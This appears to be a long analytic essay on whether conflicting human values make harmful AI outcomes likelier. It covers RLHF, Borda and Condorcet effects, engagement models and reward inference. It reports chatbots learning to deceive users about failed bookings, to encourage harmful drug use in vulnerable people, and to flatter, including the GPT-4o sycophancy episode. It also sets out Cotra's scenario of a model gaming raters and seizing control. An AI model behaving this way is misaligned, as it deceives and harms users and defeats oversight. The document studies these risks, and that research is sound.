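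Bargaining between the parts has a less obvious flaw, which is that it can shift priority toward one part over time. Kulveit and Hadshar cite a theorem by the researcher Andrew Critch about a machine that serves several parties with different beliefs. If the machine wastes no chance to benefit one party without hurting another, it must gradually give priority to the party whose beliefs best predict what the machine observes. Suppose two parties start with equal weight, and one gives rain an 80% chance while the other gives it 20%. If it rains, their weights become four to one, and after a second rainy day with the same forecasts, sixteen to one. Both parties accept the arrangement in advance because each expects to be right.

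But a person's parts have limited capacity for thought. A part with complicated values may use much of its capacity working out what it wants, while a part with simple values can use nearly all of it to predict the world. The part with simple values would then gradually take over whether or not its values are better, which Kulveit and Hadshar call "somewhat cruel".

They have a similar worry about markets. If parts traded computing power for influence, values that are easy to compute would gain more influence, or there would be pressure to simplify the complicated ones. Participants could also collude, which is why working markets usually have regulators. They think coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had grown further together, at least addresses the right problem. But nobody has turned it into a usable training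 objective. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Kulveit said that AI safety still lacks a good mathematical way to describe agents made of smaller agents.

In a later online comment, Kulveit was a little more hopeful. He still thought that repeated rounds of AIs helping to build stronger AIs could take a bundle of conflicting values to arbitrary places, some of them very bad. He also still distrusted assuming the problem away or leaving it to future systems. But he observed that existing AIs already extrapolate human values a good deal, with results that sometimes seem "surprisingly sane". He wrote that we may be lucky, or that more of morality may be convergent, so that different starting points lead to similar conclusions.

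This is evidence against the most pessimistic version of his argument, though it comes from systems whose conclusions people can still read and reject. Someone who replied to him doubted that extrapolation matters for human survival, since people could order an AI not to extrapolate to conclusions that involve torturing or killing them. That would help if the AI followed orders, but getting it to follow them is a separate problem from deciding what they should be.

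### Objectives that leave questions open

Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, reached a similar worry through moral philosophy. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2018) starts from proofs that no ranking of possible populations can respect all of people's strong moral intuitions about them. The main theorems come from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, and an older puzzle associated with Derek Parfit shows how such contradictions arise. Imagine three worlds, with a score for how well each person's life goes:

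| World | Population | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| B | the same 1 million at 101, and 99 million more at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| C | 100 million people at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

Lives at 1 or 3 are barely worth living, and lives at 100 are excellent. B seems better than A, because the original million gain and the extra people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because people are equal and better off on average. But A seems better than C, where everyone's life is barely worth living. These judgements form a cycle, like the flat-hunter's preferences, but here people can still hold each judgement after careful thought. Arrhenius derived contradictions from weaker assumptions, which are harder to give up.

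Arrow's theorem about voting proves that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Eckersley thinks the theorem may not apply to an AI, because it assumes that the rule uses only rankings, whereas an AI might also learn how strongly people feel. But neither that information nor learning values from human behaviour solves the problem of the three worlds, because any complete ranking of them must contradict at least one of the three judgements.

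Eckersley regards objective functions in the strict mathematical sense as a practical danger. Such a function places every outcome in a single ranking, so it always produces an answer and gives no indication that the question was in dispute. A medical system or an autonomous weapon with such an objective could violate a strong moral intuition without any sign of doubt. Eckersley advises against using strict objective functions in any system that makes high-stakes decisions about human lives, including rigidly rule-based bureaucracies.

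He proposes uncertain objectives instead. One kind is a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. If it puts B above A and C above B, it must also put C above A to be consistent, which contradicts the remaining judgement. A partial ranking that contradicts none of the three judgements must therefore leave at least two of them open. The other kind gives probabilities to several complete rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the three judgements, so the probabilities of breaking each one must add up to at least 1. The system must therefore give at least one judgement a one-in-three chance or more of being wrong. For a cycle of $n$ judgements, the minimum is $1/n$.

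Eckersley ends with two conjectures, neither of which he proves. He suspects that powerful agents with open-ended objectives that contain no uncertainty will nearly always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives won't do so unless the others threaten a wide range of those objectives. If both are true, the danger comes from forcing conflicting values into a single ranking, not from the conflict itself. An AI trained by perfectly coherent people would also have an objective with no uncertainty and, on his view, would be just as inclined to disempower them. Human incoherence might even help, by giving developers a reason to build uncertainty into the objective.

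However, the uncertainty might not last. *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay by John Wentworth and a co-author, describes two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto swapping it for another. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but anchovy is John's least favourite and David's favourite. John therefore vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They would do better if each sometimes gave up his veto, because they could then get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. If they choose at random when each gives way, they can get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Once they make this deal, they behave like one agent with a complete ranking.

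In *Why Not Subagents*, Wentworth and his co-author conclude that any system with gaps of this kind in its preferences has an incentive to close them, so conflicting parts could turn into a consistent optimizer. A commenter objected that their argument considers only one decision rule, a veto that ignores future swaps. If another rule avoids the loss without closing the gaps, their argument doesn't refute Eckersley's proposal.

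### If alignment has no final solution

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) also considers the lack of a unique target. He separates deciding what an AI should be aligned with from finding out what people want and keeping up as their values change. He adds that AI may itself cause some of those changes. If people who use AI every day gradually accept systems that act more independently, those systems will do well by standards they helped to create, which he calls performative target shift. This can happen because millions of people get used to how AI behaves, even if no assistant deliberately changes its user.

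Großmann infers that alignment can't be verified once and for all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, wants AI development to stop until researchers have solved the alignment problem. Großmann thinks this treats an ongoing task as a problem that can be solved permanently, and that waiting for the solution may delay measures that people need now, such as monitoring AI's effects on society and holding those who deploy it responsible. A supporter of the halt could agree that alignment needs ongoing work and conclude that the halt should last longer. Waiting reduces safety mainly if development continues in the meantime, or if current systems are already doing harm.

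Some philosophers would align AI with principles produced by a fair process rather than with a fixed set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for a single correct set, but he says it replaces the question of which values are right with the question of which process is fair. Others argue that developers can manage conflicting objectives without resolving the conflict. Großmann agrees that useful systems don't need consistent objectives, though someone still has to keep making the trade-offs.

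The rest of his argument hardly depends on incoherence. He argues that no general method can guarantee good behaviour in every situation, even with a fixed target, and that individually aligned AIs can cause harm as a group. Both claims could be true even if everyone had identical values. Only performative target shift gives incoherence a causal role, because it works by changing values that are open to influence. Otherwise, his argument mainly removes a reason for reassurance. Readers who expected solving alignment to keep AI safe should worry more, even though AI is no more dangerous than before.

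### The argument in five premises

The argument that incoherence makes a catastrophe more likely needs more than the fact that people's values conflict. Its strongest version has five premises:

1. Exploitation: a strong optimizer will find contradictions in human feedback and use them to raise its score in ways that people wouldn't endorse.
2. Arbitrary settlement: where values conflict, training will settle the conflict through accidents of the data or the method, rather than for reasons that people would accept.
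3. A consistent optimizer: the trained AI will pursue its settlement steadily, instead of being as conflicted as the people who trained it.
4. High cost: a wrong settlement, pursued with great power, would destroy most of what people value.
5. Permanence: people won't be able to revise the settlement later.

Whether each premise is true depends mostly on evidence about how AI systems behave and how institutions respond to them. Incoherence enters the argument through the premises about exploitation and arbitrary settlement. The premises that the harm is severe and permanent would matter just as much if coherent people had trained an AI towards a wrong goal, so someone who thinks people will always be able to correct AI has little reason to fear incoherence in particular. The premise that the AI will be a consistent optimizer contradicts Heylighen's view that an AI trained on mixed motives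 will keep them mixed.

For incoherent values to lead to a permanent loss of most of what people value, an AI must either exploit the incoherence or settle it arbitrarily, and the resulting harm must be both severe and permanent. A severe harm that people could undo a year later wouldn't be a catastrophe in this sense. The argument also assumes that the AI optimizes fairly consistently, because one that wavered between liberty and equality might preserve some of both.

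People could permanently lose control to an AI even if it governed them well. The AI also wouldn't have to settle trade-offs arbitrarily, because people would lose control whichever trade-off it prevented them from revising. Exploitation is the most direct route. An AI that gains approval by changing what people want, or by playing rival groups off against each other, could leave nobody both willing and able to switch it off. It would have to be consistent about keeping control, but could be inconsistent about everything else.

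Extinction would necessarily be severe and permanent, since nobody would be left to reverse the mistake. But exploitation and arbitrary settlement are much harder to apply to it, because people are largely united against extinction. A commenter on *The self-unalignment problem*, avturchin, suggested telling an AI to do what people say and cause no damage, since death and destruction are simpler to describe than a good future. Another commenter, Matthew Opitz, asked whether copying a mind into a computer would count as death, and Kulveit added that a strict ban on damage could forbid doing anything at all. These problems make the rule hard to write, but killing everyone would clearly break it.

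Incoherence would therefore have to lead to extinction through a conflict about something else. For instance, an AI that gave preventing suffering complete priority over other values might aim for the empty future that some people already consider ideal. It would have to apply that priority very consistently, because even a modest remaining concern for the people already alive could stop it.

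## Whether a stronger optimizer turns inconsistent feedback into harm

If the exploitation premise is true, a system that searches harder for whatever people choose or approve of should, past some point, leave them worse off by their own standards. Researchers can check this on existing systems.

### A platform that means well

The example of the guest who empties the bowl of potato chips comes from a mathematical model of online platforms by Kleinberg and colleagues. The platform's only goal is its users' happiness, but it can observe only how long they stay. The researchers deliberately leave out advertising revenue, so any harm must come from misreading users' behaviour.

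A user views a series of items, such as short videos. Four numbers determine what happens:

- $p$ is the chance that an item hooks her impulsive self, in which case she views the next one without stopping to decide.
- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that her reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- $v$ is the average value of an item to her reflective self while its interest lasts.
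- $W$ is the value of what she could do elsewhere in the time that one item takes.

Her reflective interest lasts for an average of $1/(1-q)$ items, and each of them leaves her better off by $v-W$. After that she would like to leave, but she stays until an item fails to hook her. This takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each costs her $W$. Her expected utility $S$, judged by her reflective self, and the expected number of items $T$ are therefore

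$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Her reflective self knows how visits tend to go. If the first formula comes out negative she stays away, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose that $v=2$, $W=1$ and $q=0.8$, and that the platform tries out content with a stronger and stronger hold on the impulsive self:

| Chance of being hooked ($p$) | Items viewed | Utility |
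|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

The platform can see only the middle column, which looks like steady progress. If it raises $p$ any further, the user quits and the number of items drops from ten to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only $p$ varies, the content that keeps people longest gives them zero utility.

Longer sessions can also mean that the user is better off. If $p$ stays at 0 and better content raises $q$ from 0.8 to 0.9, the user again views ten items, but now her utility is 10. The platform can't tell from the length of her visit which of the two changes has happened.

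More enjoyable content is often also harder to put down. Suppose that $v = 2 + p$. Utility then climbs from 5 to about 6.5 as sessions lengthen from 5 items to 6.2, but falls after that and reaches zero at about 14.5 items. A platform would therefore help its users by optimizing session length a little, but would destroy everything they gained by optimizing it fully. The exploitation premise describes this pattern, which requires neither malice nor cleverness.

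In this model, however, even the worst platform leaves its users no worse off than if it didn't exist, because the reflective self can judge what a visit is worth and refuse to come. People lose this protection if they misjudge how a visit will go or can't avoid the service. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a mild example, in which friends share a platform's videos through other apps, so people start watching without having chosen to visit.

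A well-meaning platform also has other ways to tell whether people stay out of interest or on impulse. It can survey them about whether they spent their time well, or check whether fewer people visit as sessions get longer. It can also suggest a break. Someone who is still interested will carry on afterwards, while someone who leaves at once was probably staying on impulse. In this model, a platform that understands its users' inner conflicts can treat them better, if that is its goal.

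### What it is worth to know someone's weaknesses

A system with other aims could use the same understanding against people. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than to know their values. To get its way, an AI that knows only what a person wants has to give her some of it, but an AI that knows only her irrationalities can exploit them without giving her anything.

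They illustrate this with a simulated recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and scores a point whenever she watches to the end. Five features of each video appeal to her tastes, such as its genre and storyline, and five work on her weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The probability that she finishes it is

$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

where $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and her tastes, and $\Delta_p$ is the distance between its tricks and the ones she falls for. Only the match with her tastes does her any good. Her benefit is $10 - 100\,\Delta_R^2$, on a scale where zero means that she might as well have done something else.

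A recommender that knew everything about its users and maximized completed videos got them to finish about 77% of the videos it chose, but their average benefit was about −2.4. Another recommender with the same knowledge always chose the video the user would like best. Users finished only about 46% of its choices, and their average benefit was about +3.

Both recommenders knew the users' weaknesses, so the difference between −2.4 and +3 comes entirely from their goals. The claim that knowing people's weaknesses is more dangerous than knowing their tastes depends on the model's assumption that matching tastes benefits people and exploiting weaknesses doesn't. The two kinds of knowledge were equally useful for getting videos watched. The simulation better supports another worry, that keeping an AI ignorant of people's weaknesses won't protect them for long. A recommender that initially knew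 only its users' tastes did them less harm at first, but it learned their weaknesses from what they watched, and its choices got worse for them.

Gorman and Armstrong define irrationality broadly, as any departure from perfectly rational pursuit of one's preferences, so a person with consistent values could be irrational just by being bad at getting what she wants. But inconsistent values make the problem harder, because someone must decide which features count as tastes and which as weaknesses. Gorman and Armstrong cite an earlier proof that behaviour alone can't determine which are which, so designers must add assumptions, for instance that moral values matter more than matters of taste. Asking a viewer may not settle it either if she loves cliffhangers on some evenings and resents them on others.

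### Language models that learn from approval

Unlike a recommender, which can only choose from what already exists, a language model writes the answer that people judge. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how a model uses this freedom. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that its developers had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further to earn a thumbs-up from users, who were simulated by other language models.

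In one setting, people told the chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of answers that encouraged them, so the chatbot learned to give such answers. In another, it tried to book a ticket for a customer, but the booking tool failed where the customer couldn't see it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about the trip, such as by asking whether the customer really wanted to go to New York in that weather. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks when someone was unsure about trying a harmful activity for the first time, and to agree with users' political opinions however extreme they were. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training and grew stronger with more training.

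Because not everybody with a drug problem would realistically reward encouragement, Williams and colleagues reran the first setting with a population in which only 2% did. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sensible advice. It recognized them from background descriptions hinting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the effect persisted when the descriptions omitted those hints. This model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the harmful behavior.

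Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and instead talked customers out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

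The experiment involved no real people, and its designers chose settings in which they expected problems. It shows that a model trained on flawed feedback learns to exploit the flaws, but not how common such flaws are. It also doesn't establish that stronger optimizers do more harm. Williams and colleagues expect them to, but the harm didn't increase much when they trained over conversations of up to ten steps. They attribute this to unstable training.

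A few months later, something similar happened to a product with about 500 million weekly users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward for thumbs-up ratings from users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

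Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and OpenAI went ahead because the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of its pre-release evaluations specifically measured flattery.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames the model's flattery on too much attention to "short-term feedback" and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That sounds like the conflict between an impulsive and a reflective self, but the evidence is indirect. OpenAI doesn't show that the people who approved of the flattery later objected to it, and it changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed. The episode also gives some support to the lower-risk view, because competing signals had been restraining the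 model, much as Heylighen says competing concerns restrain an animal, and the trouble began when one of those signals lost influence.

A mathematical account of the same failure appeared the following year. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, ask when training on human comparisons makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. They use the standard solution for training with a KL penalty, in which each answer's probability grows in proportion to $e^{r/\tau}$. Let $a$ be the probability that the reference model agrees with the false belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ over its agreeing answers, and $m_0$ the same average over its correcting answers. After training, the probability of agreement is

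$$\frac{a\,m_1}{a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_0}$$

Training therefore makes agreement more likely exactly when $m_1 > m_0$. When $\tau$ is small, the exponential weights the highest scores heavily, so a few answers with very high scores can outweigh many with middling ones.

In an invented example, every answer that corrects the user scores 1. Nine in ten answers that agree with the user are weak and score 0, but the tenth is charming and scores 4. Correcting answers therefore have the higher average score, 1 compared with 0.4. Suppose the reference model agrees half the time. With a strong penalty, $\tau = 5$, training lowers agreement to 48%. Weakening the penalty to $\tau = 1$ raises agreement to 70%, and $\tau = 0.5$ raises it to 98%. A developer who tested this reward model only with the strong penalty would conclude that it makes the chatbot more honest.

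Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models. They took factual questions in which the user voices a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and had the reward models score them. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then optimized harder by having a language model write more and more answers to each question and keeping only the highest-scoring one. This made the model agree with false beliefs more often on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, but more truthful on the others, which were the majority.

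As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. They prove that when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$, the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising is $\tau \ln(m_1/m_0)$. In the invented example, this is about 0.85 at $\tau = 1$ and 1.85 at $\tau = 0.5$, so a penalty just large enough for moderate optimization would be too small under stronger optimization. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training. If the detector is flawed, the model may learn to exploit its flaws instead.

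### Learning what the rater wants to hear

Flattery and false bookings are far less harmful than a catastrophe, but Ajeya Cotra (2022) describes how they could lead to one in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. She imagines a company, Magma, that uses human ratings to train a model called Alex on a wide range of difficult tasks. Her argument assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training eventually produces models able to do science by themselves, and that companies guard against everyday misbehaviour but not against a takeover. She finds the assumption about training plausible. She makes the other two to show what would happen without special precautions, and doesn't claim they are true.

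Alex would learn how its raters' biases affect its reward, much as a student learns how a professor's politics affect grades. When raters are wrong, as they sometimes are, Alex would get more reward for saying what they believe than for saying what is true. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have gotten more reward by keeping quiet about the Earth's motion around the Sun. People also tend to like quick fixes, neglect rare disasters and overlook small harms to large numbers of people. A model that can predict these errors can get extra reward each time they occur. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game".

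More careful raters would catch more tricks, but Cotra doubts that they would make Alex honest, because Alex would look for the mistakes they still make. An honest model could get as much reward as a manipulative one only if deception never increased reward, and even then it wouldn't get more. If deception increases reward in even a few situations, a model that looks for those situations gets more reward than an honest one.

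Cotra doesn't regard manipulating raters as a catastrophe in itself, since employees and politicians do much the same. She worries about what the strategy would lead to once many copies of Alex are running research and people no longer understand what the copies do. Alex could then secure its rewards, or almost any other goal it might have, by taking control and keeping it. If people stopped one attempt and punished it, Alex might learn to wait for a better opportunity. The result would be a permanent loss of human control, and possibly extinction.

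The experiments with simulated users support the early part of this story. Williams and colleagues found that harmful habits learned in one setting often spread to others. But when they had a model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and hardly ever as a way to please her. This looks more like self-deception than like Cotra's calculating student, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer. None of these experiments tested whether a model would go from pleasing people to overpowering them.

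### Would consistent people be any safer?

A critic can accept all this evidence and still deny that it has anything to do with incoherent values, because any proxy will contain errors and an optimizer will find them. We can test this objection by asking which of the harms would disappear if the same people had consistent values but kept their mistakes about facts.

Many of these harms would still occur if people's values were consistent. A customer who thanks a chatbot for a booking that doesn't exist may have consistent preferences but be unable to see the error message. A rater who shares a user's mistaken belief will prefer answers that agree with it, even if his values are consistent. The Church's objection to a moving Earth was a mistake about astronomy. Gorman and Armstrong also cite an experiment with a recommender in which people clicked more because they couldn't find what they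 were looking for, so maximizing clicks would have made their search harder.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, when the content that keeps people longest isn't the content that serves them best, it must either hook the impulsive self more or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item. The second can happen even to someone with no impulsive self. Suppose she wants to learn how to fix a tap, with $W = 1$ and $p = 0$. A clear set of videos with $v = 3$ and $q = 0.8$ takes her 5 items and gives her a utility of 10. A padded set with $v = 1.5$ and $q = 0.9$ takes her 10 items and gives her a utility of 5. A platform that maximizes viewing time will choose the padded set and halve her utility, even though her preferences are consistent.

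But the other route does depend on inner conflict. In the table above, the user's utility falls from 5 to 0 only because her impulsive self can overrule her reflective self. Without this conflict, the content with the strongest hooks would not keep her there, and she would leave after five items with a utility of 5. On this route, incoherence contributes to the harm itself, as well as affecting our reasons for expecting it.

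The users who reward encouragement to take drugs are probably the closest parallel among the language-model experiments, if part of them wants to stop. Whether consistency would protect them depends on which part prevails. A user who wholeheartedly wanted to stop would give the encouraging answer a thumbs-down, and the chatbot would learn to help him stop, but one who wholeheartedly wanted the drug would still give that answer a thumbs-up. The second user would get what he wanted, but most people would be no happier with the result.

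An optimizer can also exploit inconsistency only if it follows a pattern. If someone chooses between two answers at random, her ratings average out and favor neither. But if she reliably approves of angry advice late at night and regrets it in the morning, a system that knows the time can exploit this. Shapira and colleagues trace flattery to a steady bias in people's comparisons. When comparisons are too inconsistent for any set of scores to fit them, answers that agree with the user may not score higher, even though raters tend to prefer them. This kind of inconsistency makes the outcome harder to predict but doesn't push it towards flattery.

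The clearest way to exploit incoherent values would be to lead someone round a cycle of preferences. A letting agent could charge the flat-hunter £10 for each move to a flat she prefers. After three moves she would be back where she started and £30 poorer. None of these experiments shows an AI doing anything like this. The evidence concerns people who are torn between what they want now and what they want later, people who like to hear that they are right, and people who don't know all the facts.

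Cotra's argument therefore doesn't depend heavily on human values being incoherent. It requires only a few situations in which deception is rewarded more than honesty, and evaluators' ignorance alone creates plenty of them. If everyone's values became consistent, Alex would still have most of its opportunities to deceive.

Defenders of the higher-risk view can reply that this may change. Better information can, in principle, correct raters' ignorance. If the customer sees the error message, she will rate the false booking correctly, and AI systems may help raters check much harder things. But a drinker who wants both to drink and to stop already knows that alcohol is bad for him, and more information won't settle which wish the optimizer should serve. As raters get better at spotting plain mistakes, inner conflict could make up a growing share of the remaining weaknesses in their feedback.

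The filtering experiment by Williams and colleagues only partly supports this reply. The model that screened conversations easily identified encouragement of drug use as harmful but had more trouble with the subtler tricks in the booking setting. So an outsider could deal with inner conflict more easily than with missing information, although the chatbot still learned some harmful encouragement from borderline conversations that got through the filter. The outsider's task was easy partly because nearly everyone sides with the part of a drug user that wants to stop. When someone is torn between her career and her family, an outsider would have no such agreement to rely on and would have to choose a side for her.

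## Whether training settles value conflicts arbitrarily

An AI that learned from people with conflicting values still has to favor one value over another when it acts, just as a person torn between her career and her family does. According to the higher-risk view, which value the AI favors depends on accidents of the data or the training method. A settlement is arbitrary in this sense if it would have come out differently after a change that nobody regards as a reason for a different outcome, such as showing raters a different selection of answers. An unpopular settlement needn't be arbitrary; for example, a developer might openly decide that its chatbot will never give medical advice, and defend the decision.

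Suppose a user who has just learned that she has a serious illness asks a chatbot how long she is likely to live. It could give a frank estimate (answer A), comfort her without giving a figure (B), or refer her to her doctor (C). The raters fall into three groups of equal size:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (frank) | B (comfort) | C (referral) |
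| 2 | B (comfort) | C (referral) | A (frank) |
| 3 | C (referral) | A (frank) | B (comfort) |

Each ranking makes sense by itself. Group 3, for instance, thinks a doctor should break the news, but if a chatbot does answer, it should tell the truth. Together the rankings form a Condorcet cycle, as in the flatmates' dinner example. Two thirds of the raters prefer frankness to comfort, two thirds prefer comfort to a referral, and two thirds prefer a referral to frankness.

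### The comparison nobody made

Pásztor and colleagues use a cycle like this one to show that the outcome of RLHF depends on which pairs of answers the raters see. Suppose the raters compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C, perhaps because the reference model seldom produced those two answers together. The reward model can then match both majorities exactly by scoring A $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, above B, and B the same distance above C. This puts A 1.39 above C, so the reward model predicts that 80% of people prefer a frank answer to a referral, when only a third do.

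Training the chatbot on these scores magnifies the error. If the reference model gives the three answers equally often, their probabilities under the standard solution are in the ratio 4:2:1 at $\tau = 1$, and the chatbot is frank 57% of the time. At $\tau = 0.1$ the ratio becomes $4^{10} : 2^{10} : 1$, and the chatbot is frank 99.9% of the time.

A different gap in the data would have produced a different winner:

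| Pair the raters never compare | Answer that wins | Answer that two thirds prefer to the winner |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | A (frank) | C (referral) |
| A and B | B (comfort) | A (frank) |
| B and C | C (referral) | B (comfort) |

In every row, the winner would have lost the missing comparison. The same option also wins if raters make that comparison less often than the others. If they compare A with C half as often as the other two pairs, the best fit scores A about 0.17 above B and 0.34 above C. At $\tau = 0.1$, that small lead is enough to make the chatbot frank 82% of the time.

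If a careful developer has raters compare all three pairs equally often, the answers get equal scores, as the flatmates' dishes did, and training doesn't change the chatbot's behavior. If the reference model referred 70% of such patients to their doctors, the trained chatbot will too. The referral rate therefore depends on the text the model learned from before raters were involved.

Even this assumes unlimited data. With about 2,000 comparisons, chance typically leaves gaps of around 0.05 between scores that should be equal. At $\tau = 0.01$, a gap of 0.05 makes the higher-scoring answer about 150 times as likely as the other. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* reports an experiment of this kind with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The simulated raters had cyclic colour preferences, and the 2,048 comparisons were split evenly among the three colour pairs. After RLHF,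 the model named green with probability one. When trained with a method designed to preserve several answers, it named each colour about a third of the time.

### When the majority's favourite loses

RLHF can also reject a clear majority choice when there is no cycle. If group 2 is removed and 40% of the raters belong to group 1 and 60% to group 3, a majority ranks the referral first, and the referral beats each of the other answers by 60 to 40. Yet if raters compare all pairs equally often, the reward model scores frankness highest, and at $\tau = 0.1$ the chatbot is frank about 95% of the time.

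This happens because the fitted scores rank answers by their total number of wins. The Borda count, an election method, produces the same ranking. With three candidates, it gives two points for each first place, one for each second and none for each last. For every five raters, frankness gets 7 points, the referral 6 and comfort 2. *Jackpot!* works through the same numbers with colours, using a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues that links RLHF to the Borda count. When the researchers trained Gemma on these preferences, the model almost always named the colour in the position of the frank answer. When they removed the least popular colour and trained again, the majority's favourite won.

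The comforting answer therefore determines the result, although nobody ranks it first. Everyone prefers the frank answer to the comforting one, but only 60% prefer the referral to the comforting one, so the frank answer gets more wins from these comparisons.

The Borda count can reasonably be defended. No rater puts frankness last, whereas 40% put the referral last, so someone who values compromise might deliberately choose frankness. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the Borda count also satisfies Pareto optimality, meaning it never ranks an answer above one that everyone prefers to it. But the outcome is still partly an accident, because the referral would have won with the same raters and the same opinions if the reference model had never produced the comforting answer.

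The link to the Borda count is exact only if the reward model can give any score to any answer, as *Axioms* also points out. Real reward models have to score similar texts similarly. More encouragingly, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. But the recorded majority is then just one person, so the chatbot would follow the evaluators who happened to see each pair, and they might not agree with most of the population.

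### How often no answer wins

The problem would be a curiosity if cycles were rare, but the proof by Liu and colleagues suggests that they are common when there are many possible answers. For $n$ answers and at least three raters, their bound is

$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \geq 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. In the simplest version, every rater independently draws a strict ranking of the answers, and all rankings are equally likely. In the more general one, each answer has a weight. A rater picks her first choice with probabilities proportional to the weights, picks her second choice from the remaining answers in the same way, and continues until she has ranked them all. The weights must stay between two fixed limits, and the constants then depend on those limits and on the number of raters.

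The general theorem is better evidence about panels of raters than about whole populations, because its result depends on the number of raters. Under its assumptions, a rater prefers an answer with weight 2 to an answer with weight 1 two times out of three. In a large enough population, majorities would therefore follow the weights, which form a consistent ranking, and cycles would disappear unless some weights were equal. The theorem predicts cycles because a limited number of people judge a huge number of answers, and chance reverses some of the close contests. However, Liu and colleagues also cite cyclic preferences in real-world data.

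A cycle among three answers hardly matters if a fourth beats each of them in a majority vote. Liu and colleagues give an example of this, but they also prove that the chance of some answer beating all the others falls to zero as the number of answers, $n$, grows. With three raters it falls roughly as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and with many raters almost as fast as $1/n$. When there is no such answer, a majority will prefer some alternative to whichever answer a developer chooses.

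Still, these assumptions probably fit a choice among a thousand decent condolence letters better than a choice among three positions on telling patients the truth. No letter beats all the others, but it makes little difference which one the model writes. The conflict over telling patients the truth is more serious because people fall into groups with settled views, and the theorem's assumption of independent random rankings leaves out such groups.

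### Behaviour that fits opposite preferences

The discussion so far has assumed that each rater knows what she wants. An AI that learns from people's behaviour must also decide which of their choices express what they want and which are lapses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour can't settle this. Gorman and Armstrong rely on this proof in their work on recommenders.

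They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much she values it. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her skill, biases and weaknesses. An observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$.

If a patient always asks for the frank answer, one explanation is that she values frankness at 1 and other answers at 0, and always picks what she values most. Another is that she values frankness at −1 and other answers at 0, and always picks what she values least. Both explanations predict the same choices, but an AI that accepted the first would be frank with her, while one that accepted the second would avoid frankness to protect her from her own choices.

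More observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows what she would do in every situation. They prove that preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. Reversing the sign of both adds only a few instructions, so the reversed reading is about as simple as the original. They also argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account of a person would be more complicated than several absurd ones, since it has to specify how strong each of her biases is. In one of the absurd accounts, she wants nothing and acts for no reason.

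The consequences could in principle be severe. If an AI assumes nothing about how people err, then whatever it does, its loss will be at least half the largest possible under some reward function compatible with their behaviour.

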